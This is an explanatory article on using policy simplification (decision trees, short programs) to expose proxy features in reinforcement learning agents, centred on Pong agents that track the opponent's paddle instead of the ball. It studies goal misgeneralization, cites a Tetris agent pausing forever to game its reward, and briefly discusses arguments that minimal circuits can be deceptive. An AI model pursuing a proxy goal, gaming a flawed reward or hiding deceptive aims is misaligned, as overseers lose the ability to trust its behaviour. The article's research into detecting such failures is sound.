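# Using policy simplification to reveal the proxy features a trained agent relies on

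## Proxy features, shortcuts and what it means to simplify a policy

Policy simplification means replacing a trained agent's decision rule with a smaller one that performs almost as well. Engineers simplify policies to save computation, to make a controller small enough to verify mathematically, or to make it readable. An agent can score well by following something that merely happened to accompany its goal during training, and a readable rule of a few lines might reveal this where a large neural network does not.

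Such agents come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The total reward over an episode (one run of the game or task) is the return, which researchers usually average over many episodes. A policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. In a small problem the policy can be a table with a row for each state. In a large one it is usually a neural network, which people need additional steps to understand, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The return measures how well a policy performs but doesn't show which parts of the observation the policy uses.

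### Shortcuts and proxy features

The term shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Its examples come mostly from image recognition. One classifier recognised cows well only when they were on grassland. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make reasonably good predictions by combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

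They also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Test scores can't distinguish these rules as long as the test images resemble the training images. Randomising the size of the objects would rule out pixel counting.

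Shape is the intended feature in this task, the part of the observation that the designers meant the system to act on. Location is a proxy feature, which accompanies the intended feature in training and can replace it there, but not everywhere. A policy relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its actions. Reliance therefore depends on the particular policy and can't be determined from the training data alone. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to position.

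### Goal misgeneralization

When an agent acts over many steps, following a proxy can look like pursuing a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that stayed competent in a new setting but pursued the wrong thing, such as the end of a level instead of the coin that used to be there. Such an agent was trained on a reward R, which they call its intended objective, but in the new setting it appears to optimise a different reward R′, which they call its behavioral objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns low reward under R in the new setting because it capably pursues R′.

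The definition of goal misgeneralization makes "acting capably" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is a mixture of goal-seekers, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R with prior weights η. The other, p_dev(τ), is a similar mixture over unoptimised "devices", which are fixed policies that need not be aiming at anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward at test time is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. An agent that gets stuck in a corner doesn't meet the second condition, since no goal explains its path well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

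This differs from exploiting a badly written reward. In an example Geirhos and colleagues use, a program pauses Tetris forever to avoid losing, which scores well because the reward is flawed. A misgeneralizing agent scores badly, even though its reward may have been perfectly specified. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn than the objective, either because it uses simpler features or because it yields reward more often along the way.

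*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a level of a game separates a proxy goal from the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, so training on it never penalizes an agent that pursues the proxy optimally. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses a definite amount C of true return. The same idea applies to single features, where a distinguishing test is a situation in which relying on the proxy feature leads to a different action than relying on the intended feature.

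Their first theorem shows that an agent can misgeneralize if distinguishing levels are rare enough in training. The theorem assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy within ε of the best achievable return. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, then at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, that policy falls short of the best true return there by more than βC. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy. In their experiments, though, standard training produced misgeneralizing agents until distinguishing levels reached about 10% of training in two grid-world tasks and about 1% in a third.

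Abdel Sadek and colleagues also distinguish shortcut reward functions from shortcut policies. An agent may base a few of its decisions on a proxy feature without pursuing a proxy goal. Simplification could in principle expose either, because it shows the features behind the agent's actions.

### Return or fidelity

Write J(π) for the return of the original policy π, and C(π′) for the complexity of a candidate π′, counted in whatever unit suits its form. Simplification is then the problem of finding

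minimum C(π′) subject to J(π′) ≥ (1 − ε) J(π),

where ε is the loss one will tolerate, say 0.01. (This assumes positive returns. Where the score is a cost, such as a number of steps, the inequality turns round.) The original policy enters this problem only as a number, J(π). Any policy that reaches the bar will do, including one that gets there by entirely different means.

The alternative is to ask for fidelity, which is how often the simplified policy acts as the original does on a stated set of situations:

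F(π′) = share of situations s in D for which π′(s) = π(s).

One then maximises F within a limit on complexity, so the objective now depends on every action the original takes in D. The choice of D matters a good deal, because a surrogate (a simple model fitted to a complex one and read as an explanation of it) may match the original closely in familiar situations but not in others.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the mapping problem, finding a tree that reproduces one fixed policy, from the synthesis problem, finding the best-scoring tree of limited depth. A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests on the state, with an action at the end of each branch. The two problems have different answers in an example where a robot must leave a slippery maze in as few steps as possible. The optimal policy needs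 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that reproduces it has four layers of tests. The best tree with two layers needs 13.3 steps, about 4% more. Under this tree, the robot avoids a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and moves badly if it slips in there. The smaller tree therefore controls the robot almost as well as the optimal policy, but misrepresents how the optimal policy acts in that corner.

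In a model with 1.5 million states, the same method cut an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of performance. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report problems where some optimal policy fits in a tree of depth two, while the optimal policy from a standard solver does not fit even in depth five. Policies with equal return can therefore follow very different rules. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, optimised small trees directly for return and found that trees learned by imitating another policy did worse than the best possible tree of the same size. That is a reason to drop fidelity if the goal is a good small controller, but not if the goal is to understand what the original policy was doing.

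In practice, many methods fall between the two. VIPER, a widely used method for extracting decision trees, imitates the original policy but concentrates on states where a wrong action could do the most harm, measured by the gap between the value of the state and the value of its worst action. It gives almost no weight to disagreement in states where any action would do. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that this pulls the extracted rules towards reward and away from the agent they are meant to explain. On one StarCraft II combat task, the success rate of VIPER's explanations fell to about 40%. They propose subtracting a penalty from the return, equal to η times the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities, so that a larger η increases fidelity but reduces return.

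Even a high-fidelity surrogate may not show which features the original policy uses, because two policies can choose the same actions in every situation anyone has checked but base them on different features. Milani and colleagues warn that, with a surrogate, "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy".

### What there is to simplify

Complexity has no single measure, and researchers have cut policies down along four lines:

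- Rules. The analyst rewrites the policy as a decision tree or a short program and counts tests or lines.
- Decisions. The policy keeps its original form but chooses only in some states, with a default or random action in the rest. What counts is the number of states in which it still has to choose.
- Inputs. The analyst deletes parts of the observation, such as pixels, sensors or variables, and counts what remains.
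- Internal representations. The analyst removes connections inside the network, or compresses its memory into a small number of discrete states.

These methods provide different information about proxy features. The feature can appear explicitly in a short program. A list of the decisions that matter shows when the agent has to choose, but not what information it uses to do so. Deleting inputs can show that a variable is unnecessary, at least for the reduced policy. Simplifying internal representations can also mislead. Milani and colleagues describe how researchers convert the network of an agent with memory into a small state machine, then treat the machine as equivalent to the agent, although the agent works differently inside. Shrinking the machine can also merge states that had different meanings.

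### The hope, and where minimality can mislead

The strongest form of the argument for simplification as a diagnostic is that if we remove every part of a policy that can go without lowering its score, each part that remains must contribute to the score. If the score came from a proxy feature, that feature must be among the remaining parts, and a reader can hardly miss it when there are only a handful of them.

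Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related idea in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a hidden reasoner with its own aims that performs well only because doing so serves those aims. He suspected it could not, because a circuit that computes whether to perform well and always concludes yes could be made smaller by leaving out that step. In the comments, Wei Dai offered a counterexample more closely related to proxies. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people mostly pursue food and friends, and a minimal circuit built to match them would probably also aim directly at such subgoals. It would keep doing so even where they no longer served the original purpose. Christiano agreed with the basic point. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that if the fastest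 way to solve some family of tasks is to search for a policy, and the search finds a deceptive one for some task, then there is a task whose minimal circuit also behaves deceptively.

There is a more mundane difficulty, and for simplified policies I think it would be a mistake to treat it as minor.

Whether a part is superfluous depends on which states one checks. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this with a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal once, at the start, and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can remember the signal, and it always sees its own location. Over all possible states, the smallest sufficient set of variables is the signal and the location. But a trained agent immediately goes up if the signal is green and down if it is purple. From then on its location reveals which signal it saw, so location alone is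 enough on the states that this agent visits.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then put ice in the middle. The agents slipped from one path to the other and could no longer choose the correct goal. Suau and colleagues call this effect policy confounding because the policy itself had created the correlation between location and signal. They prove that a representation that suffices on the visited states never needs more variables than one that suffices everywhere, and sometimes needs fewer. The habit can fail even when the task stays the same, since other trajectories through the same environment are enough, as the follow-up *Breaking Habits* (2025) stresses.

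Simplifying a policy can make it rely on a proxy that the original never needed. An analyst who keeps deleting inputs as long as the agent's score doesn't drop on its usual paths will delete the signal and keep the location, even if the original agent remembered the signal throughout.

### A worked example

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose each state shows two features, g and p, each either 0 or 1. The correct action is left when g is 0 and right when g is 1, so g is the intended feature. The original policy ignores g and goes left when p is 0 and right when p is 1. The two features have the same value in 99% of training states. Each episode is a single decision with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, so the average return equals the share of correct actions, which is 0.99 for the original policy.

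An analyst now looks for a simplified policy with only one test. There are two serious candidates:

| One-test rule | Fidelity in training | Return in training | Return where g and p agree half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on p | 100% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Act on g | 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both rules are equally simple, and both meet the threshold of (1 − ε) × 0.99. If the analyst picks the rule with the higher return, the answer is g, which correctly describes what suffices for the task but not what the original policy does. This choice hides the proxy, which the original still follows and which will lead it to earn 0.50 in the setting of the last column. If the analyst picks by fidelity to the original, the answer is p, which reveals the proxy.

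The rule on g would also look like a good surrogate, because it matches the original in 99% of states. All of its errors fall in the states where the proxy matters. If an analyst measured fidelity on 100 randomly drawn training states, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that g and p agreed in all of them, and both rules would then score 100%. With 300 states, the chance is still about 5%.

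If g and p agree in every training state, the rules based on them both have 100% fidelity and a return of 1.00, so comparing their actions or scores on those states cannot distinguish them. Choosing the less complex rule may still break the tie, but it doesn't show which feature the original policy follows. For example, if p is a coordinate that takes one test to check and g is a shape that takes twenty, the analyst gets the rule based on p even if the original policy follows g.

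A distinguishing test settles it. Put the original in a state with g = 1 and p = 0. If it goes left, it followed p; if it goes right, it followed g. The same test on the simplified policy shows what that policy uses, and the two results need not match. (A real network may weigh both features, in which case one state is not enough and the analyst has to vary each feature separately.)

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran many tests of this kind. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. If an agent has learned to seek a red cross, for example, its choice between a red ring and a black cross shows whether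 colour or shape guides it more. The agents tended to rely more on shape than on colour, although an agent in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues had relied on colour. The preferences were also fairly orderly, in that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Brown and Young could set up these choices because they had picked the colours and shapes themselves. Nobody has a list of the features that an agent trained on the raw screen of a video game might use, and there are too many to vary them all. A simplified policy that acts on p gives the analyst a specific feature to test.

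## Pong: a decision tree shows an agent following its opponent's paddle

Simplifying an agent's policy in the video game Pong revealed a proxy feature that nobody had suspected. Two paddles face each other across the screen and move only up and down. The agent controls the right paddle, and the game's program controls the left one. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. To return the ball, the agent has to move its paddle to the height where the ball will arrive, so the intended feature is the ball's position. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extracted a decision tree from a Pong agent and found that the agent chose its moves by the height of the opponent's paddle.

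### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

The extraction method, VIPER, comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). Bastani et al. wanted controllers that a computer could prove safe, and a computer can check the properties of a decision tree much faster than those of a neural network.

VIPER treats the trained network as a teacher and the tree as its student. The simplest approach would be to fit the tree to the action the teacher took in each state of its recorded games, but the tree will make mistakes, and these can lead it into states the teacher never visits. If the paddle moves a little late, for example, it may end up further from the ball than the teacher would ever let it get. The tree has no examples of what to do there, so it makes more mistakes.

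An older method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), solves this by letting the student play while the teacher supplies the answers. VIPER follows the same procedure:

1. The teacher plays M games, and VIPER records each state together with the teacher's action.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree plays M games. For each state it reaches, VIPER records the action that the teacher would have taken, whatever the tree did.
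4. VIPER adds these records to all the earlier ones and fits a new tree. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has N trees.

Plain DAgger treats all disagreements between student and teacher alike. VIPER adds its weighting by the cost of the worst action, so that in Pong, for example, it matters little where the paddle drifts while the ball is flying towards the opponent. The weights come from the teacher's own estimates of future reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the teacher expects if it takes action a in state s and then plays on as usual. Let V(s) be the same quantity when it takes its preferred action. The weight of the state is

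w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all available actions. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new sample from its records, with probabilities proportional to w(s). A state where the worst action costs half a point turns up ten times as often as one where it costs a twentieth of a point. Some training methods produce no estimate of Q, and VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to each action.

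VIPER ends with N trees. The last one is not necessarily the best, so VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in cross-validation, which compares the trees on data not used to fit them.

For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score of 21 had 769 nodes, counting both tests and final actions. Plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

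Bastani and colleagues illustrate the conflict between return and fidelity with a corridor. The teacher walks left to the second-to-last cell, then steps down and collects a large reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the far right end. A student that always walks left copies the teacher everywhere except at the step down, and earns nothing. One that always walks right earns nearly as much as the teacher while disagreeing with it almost everywhere. The second student is better when judged by lost reward, but it would be a terrible description of the teacher. VIPER doesn't sacrifice fidelity to this extent, because its trees always learn from the teacher's actions and the weights only determine where copying matters most.

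A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the tree behaves like the network it was extracted from, either. Bastani and colleagues also built a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, and extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in ordinary tests. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position.

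### SCoBots: objects, relations and then a tree

A tree that tested raw pixels would be hard to read, because each test would check the brightness of a single pixel. Delfosse and colleagues therefore built Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which base their decisions on quantities that people can name. "Bottleneck" means that each stage of the agent receives only the previous stage's output.

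- Objects. The agent first receives a list of the objects on the screen, which in Pong include the player's paddle, the enemy's paddle and the ball. For each object it gets properties such as size, colour, and position in the current and previous frames.
- Relations. Fixed functions then calculate quantities from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the velocity of one.
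- Network. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from the relations and properties.
- Tree. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree.

In most of the experiments, the object list came from OCAtari, a tool that reads positions from the game console's memory and makes almost no errors. Delfosse and colleagues also tried a noisier list, in which objects went missing 5% of the time and positions were off by a few pixels. The networks still learned comparable policies in Pong and every other game but one.

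Relations such as the vertical distance between ball and paddle make the tree much easier to read. This kind of decision tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold. If it has only the heights of the ball and the paddle, it must approximate "is the ball above my paddle?" with a series of tests, such as whether the paddle is above 40, whether the ball is above 40, and whether the paddle is above 50. If the vertical distance is an input, one test is enough. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. The networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can calculate distances itself.

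Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent for 20 million frames on each of three random seeds, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they used the same algorithm to train ordinary "deep" agents, which process a stack of four black-and-white frames with a convolutional network. In Pong, the SCoBots scored 17.2 on average and the deep agents 16.4, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human reference. Restricting the agent to named objects therefore didn't make it worse at Pong.

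### The opponent as a stand-in for the ball

The decision tree let Delfosse and colleagues trace the tests that led from a single game state to an action. In their Pong example, the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed largely to ignore the ball.

The rule works because the opponent's paddle tracks the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the opponent's paddle, on the left, moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. It therefore follows the ball with a small delay. An agent that keeps its own paddle level with the opponent's will usually be level with the ball too.

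To measure how closely the two heights move together, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well two quantities fit a straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, was 99.5%. Both are high enough to make one height a very good proxy for the other.

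However, these figures come from random play. A skilled agent wins points with steep shots that the opponent can't reach, so the two heights probably separate more often in its games. But this would happen mainly while the ball is flying away from the agent, when the position of the agent's own paddle matters least, so the proxy can remain reliable when the agent has to use it.

Delfosse and colleagues point out that the game draws the ball with a flicker, so training may favour the opponent's paddle as the steadier signal. This explanation makes sense for agents that see the screen, but it is less obvious for SCoBots, which got object positions from the console's memory.

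### Hiding the opponent, and stopping it

The tree gave good reason to suspect that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, but it was not proof because the two inputs were so closely correlated. Delfosse and colleagues therefore changed the game and tested agents trained on the normal version.

In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. The scores of both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. Scores fell similarly for agents trained with DQN, another standard algorithm. One of them easily beat the opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

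NoEnemy is a fairly weak test because it both removes the information in the opponent's position and gives the network an input that never appeared in training, a Pong screen with one paddle. Neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar input, even if they did not rely on the missing object. A SCoBot has a similar problem, because the distance to an absent paddle has no sensible value. There is also no particular action that a policy following the opponent should take when there is no opponent to see, so NoEnemy can only show that the agent plays worse.

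LazyEnemy is a better test than NoEnemy because it can distinguish an agent that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent. The opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, and moves again only once the agent has hit the ball back. If the ball is coming in near the top of the screen while the opponent has stopped near the bottom, an agent that follows the ball should go up, and one that follows the opponent should go down. Every object keeps the colour and shape it had in training, so only the combination of positions and movements is new.

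*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of modified Atari games, including LazyEnemy, a version of Pong. The source code of the original games isn't available, so the modifications overwrite values in the console's memory while the game is running. Pong stores the opponent's height in memory cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game writes the old value back at the next step. At each step, LazyEnemy compares the ball's current and previous positions. If the ball is moving towards the agent, LazyEnemy returns the opponent's paddle to the height at which the paddle last hit the ball.

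PPO agents scored 16.0 in normal Pong and −12.6 in LazyEnemy. The modified game isn't inherently harder, since agents trained on it from the start reached 18.1, and human players, who weren't very good at either version, went from −13.7 to −12.2. The PPO agents still beat random play, which scored −20.1. A score of −12.6 means they won about eight points in a typical game before losing 21. They may have made some use of the ball's position, or they may have been lucky with flat shots, which arrive close to the height where the opponent stopped.

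Blüml and colleagues repeated the test with six types of agents that play from pixels, most of which they took from public collections. Each had trained on 200 million frames of the normal game.

| Training method | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six collapsed. The IMPALA agents lost only three points, and the 95% confidence intervals of their two scores overlap (7 to 11 in the normal game, 1 to 10 in LazyEnemy). Reliance on the opponent is common among Pong agents but not inevitable. It is unclear why the IMPALA agents lost so little, though Blüml and colleagues suggest that features of their training algorithm may have helped.

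They also argue that a failure counts as evidence of a shortcut only if the modified task is no harder than the original, since otherwise the agent may simply lack the skill. They checked this by having people play 15 Atari games and one variation of each. Average human scores fell in two of the games, and Pong was not one of them. (The same collection covers many other games, in which agents show comparable failures.)

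A lower score could also mean that the agent had memorised typical rallies. An opponent that has been standing still begins its next return from an unusual place, so later balls may arrive at unfamiliar angles. This would hurt an agent that relied on memorised rallies, even if it never looked at the opponent. In Blüml and colleagues' set-up, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which makes exact memorisation difficult. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole collapse, but it could account for part of it.

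A more direct test would measure the agent's actions instead of its scores. One could move only the opponent's paddle in a single state and see whether the agent chooses a different action. One could also record the position of the agent's paddle in LazyEnemy and check whether it lines up with the stationary opponent or with the ball. A confused agent's paddle would not line up consistently with either.

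### Training an agent that can't see the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training new SCoBots. These scored 17.5 in normal Pong, against 17.2 for the earlier ones, and could also play NoEnemy. They didn't need to know the opponent's position, because steep shots are hard for it to reach wherever it stands. The new agents also lacked several other features, such as colours and speeds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent, but it does show that an agent can play Pong well without seeing its opponent.

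That is a fact about the task, and it doesn't show what the earlier agents relied on. Someone who saw only the retrained agent's tree would learn nothing about why those agents failed.

Hiding the opponent isn't the only way to get an agent to follow the ball. Training on LazyEnemy breaks the correlation, and the PPO agents that did so scored 18.1 there. Delfosse and colleagues also tried adding a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height. They had estimated that a random agent needs about 2,200 steps to win a point in normal Pong, so the game gives a beginner very little guidance. With the extra reward, a starting agent hit winning shots about 2.7 times as often. The agents trained in this way did not rely on the opponent, although they could still see it. (A person can also edit an extracted program directly, without any retraining.)

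### What importance maps had suggested

Before anyone extracted the tree, researchers had tried to find out what Pong agents were doing with importance maps. Such a map colours the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the agent's output changed. Let I be the current frame, I′ the same frame with a blur around one point, and u the list of numbers from which the network calculates its action probabilities. The importance of that point is

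S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

which is half the squared distance between the two outputs. If blurring the ball makes a large difference, the ball lights up on the map.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Their saliency maps showed that while the ball was approaching, hardly anything mattered to the agent except its own paddle, "not even the ball". After the kill shot, the importance shifted almost entirely to the ball. From watching the agent play, they had guessed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top, but after seeing the maps they concluded that it was exploiting the predictability of the game and had overfitted to this particular opponent.

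Greydanus and colleagues were broadly right, six years before the SCoBot tree. But their maps did not reveal the proxy, since the opponent's paddle didn't stand out while the ball was approaching. Their agent may have used a different shortcut, or the maps may have missed something. The agent had a memory, and only the current frame was blurred, so information about the opponent from earlier frames could still affect its decision. A dark region on such a map therefore doesn't prove that the agent isn't using the object there.

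The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for their own PPO and DQN agents were misleading in the opposite direction. These agents failed when the opponent disappeared, but the maps made their play look sensible. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, and a good player watches the ball, positions its own paddle and aims away from the opponent. The highlight on the opponent was correct in that its position did affect the agents' actions, but the maps could not show whether the agents used that position to aim their shots or to work out where the ball was.

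Importance maps can detect some proxies. Greydanus and colleagues showed this by planting one, a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained one group of agents to predict the expert's moves with these hints and a control group to do so with random hints. Both groups played at least as well as humans, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. The maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games tested. When 31 students watched videos of the two kinds of agent playing Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as more robust. With importance maps added to the videos, 58.1% did.

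The hint pixels were easy to recognise as a proxy because they had no legitimate role in the game, so any importance at the top of the screen was suspicious. The opponent's paddle in Pong is different, since even an agent that plays properly has good reasons to look at it. A rule such as "move up if the opponent is higher than you" helps here because it includes a comparison between the paddles, which a bright spot on an importance map does not.

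A second group found the same pattern by simplifying a policy into equations. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built INSIGHT, a system that finds the coordinates of objects in the image and distils a neural policy into short formulas over these coordinates. GPT-4 then describes the formulas in words. The Pong policy scored 20.9. For one decision they examined, the chosen action was more sensitive to the position of the opponent's paddle than to the position of the ball. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent was exploiting the opponent's fixed behaviour, and noted the similarity to the SCoBot result.

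The formulas support this reading. In one of the expressions for moving down, the opponent's height in the previous frame has a coefficient of −2.8, while no coefficient on a ball coordinate is larger than 0.15. All coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so the coefficients are roughly comparable. Several other expressions don't contain the ball's coordinates. However, the terms for the opponent in successive frames have opposite signs and partly cancel out, so the large coefficient may overstate the opponent's influence. GPT-4's description was less reliable than the formulas and got the movement of the agent's own paddle wrong.

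### From the tree to the pixel agents

The Pong tree is only indirect evidence of what the deep agents were doing. VIPER extracted it from a SCoBot's small network, which received a list of objects and distances. The deep agents had separate networks that learned from pixels, so the tree's tests can't show what those agents respond to.

The evidence that the tree follows the opponent's paddle is strong, because its tests use the distance to the opponent and SCoBots' performance collapses when the opponent is hidden. The tree is good but indirect evidence that the small network it was trained to copy does the same. VIPER trains the tree to match the network's choices, but a tree that followed the ball would have matched most of them too, since the ball and the opponent's paddle are rarely at different heights. To be sure about the network, one would have to run it in LazyEnemy and look at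 its moves.

The evidence about the pixel agents comes from their own failures. Their collapse in NoEnemy was suggestive, but the later LazyEnemy results are much better evidence because they come from a test that distinguishes between explanations and cover several training methods. Each agent needs its own test, since applying the SCoBot tree to all Pong agents would have led to the wrong conclusion about IMPALA.

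The tree drew attention to the height of the opponent's paddle, which made it fairly obvious what to change in the game to test the agent. Pong had been a standard benchmark for about a decade, and agents that played it well gave no outward sign of a problem. The game can be modified in countless ways, and most would not have separated the position of the opponent's paddle from that of the ball.

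### A tree can only use the variables it gets

VIPER's original Pong experiment could not have revealed an agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle, because none of the tree's inputs described the opponent. Bastani and colleagues gave their tree the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. The paper counts seven variables, although this list has eight when the ball's horizontal and vertical values are counted separately.

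The teacher was a deep Q-network that played from images, so it had more information, including the position of the opponent's paddle. Bastani and colleagues mention the image input in a footnote, but they had no reason to check whether the teacher used the opponent's position, since their aim was a controller they could verify. The DQN agents that Blüml and colleagues tested dropped from a score of 19 to −15 in LazyEnemy, so this teacher quite possibly followed the opponent too.

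Suppose the teacher did move its paddle towards the opponent's height in each recorded state. The tree would have to predict these moves without the opponent's position as an input, and the best substitute among its variables is the ball's height, which is almost the same. VIPER would then produce a tree that follows the ball and gets a perfect score, hiding the proxy as the rule on g did in the earlier worked example.

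The perfect score of the 2018 tree shows only that the ball and the player's own paddle are sufficient for winning every point.

SCoBots could expose the proxy because Delfosse and colleagues had included the opponent among the objects and vertical distance among the relations. Without the opponent, the tree could not have referred to it. If they had included the opponent but not the distance, the rule might have been spread over a long series of tests that a reader could easily overlook. They didn't have to suspect the opponent in advance, but they did have to give the tree features that could describe it. This is easy for Pong, which has only three moving objects. A proxy such as a background texture or a pattern over time would not appear in a list of objects, and the tree would express it through whichever listed features happened to correlate with it.

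An analyst can check for such a gap by comparing the tree with its teacher where the usual correlations no longer hold. In LazyEnemy, a tree that uses only the ball and its own paddle as inputs would keep following the ball, while a teacher that follows the opponent would move elsewhere. This disagreement would show that the teacher was responding to something missing from the tree's variables, but the analyst would still have to work out what.

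## Editing short extracted programs, and testing agents across many Atari games

When a policy is a short program, a person can change one line and run it again to see whether a suspicious rule causes a failure. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that turns a neural policy into a Python program of a few dozen lines. One of its Pong programs tested the vertical position of the opponent's paddle and failed in LazyEnemy, a variant of the game. Replacing the paddle's position with the ball's stopped the failure.

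### From a network to a Python program

INTERPRETER copies the network in much the same way as VIPER. Kohler and colleagues fitted ten trees per run, added 10,000 steps of play for each, and kept the tree that performed best. In the Atari games, the trees received lists of object coordinates from OCAtari. Four further steps keep the result short and readable:

- Masking. INTERPRETER deletes every feature that stays constant, such as the horizontal positions of the two paddles in Pong or the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. In Seaquest this cuts the list from 172 features to 54.
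- Differences. Besides single features, the tree can test the difference between any two of them, such as the height of the paddle minus the height of the ball.
- A cap on leaves. A leaf is an endpoint of the tree, where it picks an action. A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes, so one with about 16 nodes has eight leaves and seven tests.
- Conversion. The method rewrites the tree as if-else statements and merges redundant branches.

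SCoBots also used distances between objects, but people had to choose which kinds of relation to include. INTERPRETER generates the difference between every pair of features, so masking matters a lot for memory. With 172 features there are 14,706 pairs, and with 54 there are 1,431. Without masking, the computer ran out of memory in the games with the longest feature lists. Some of the differences have no obvious meaning. For example, the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's height.

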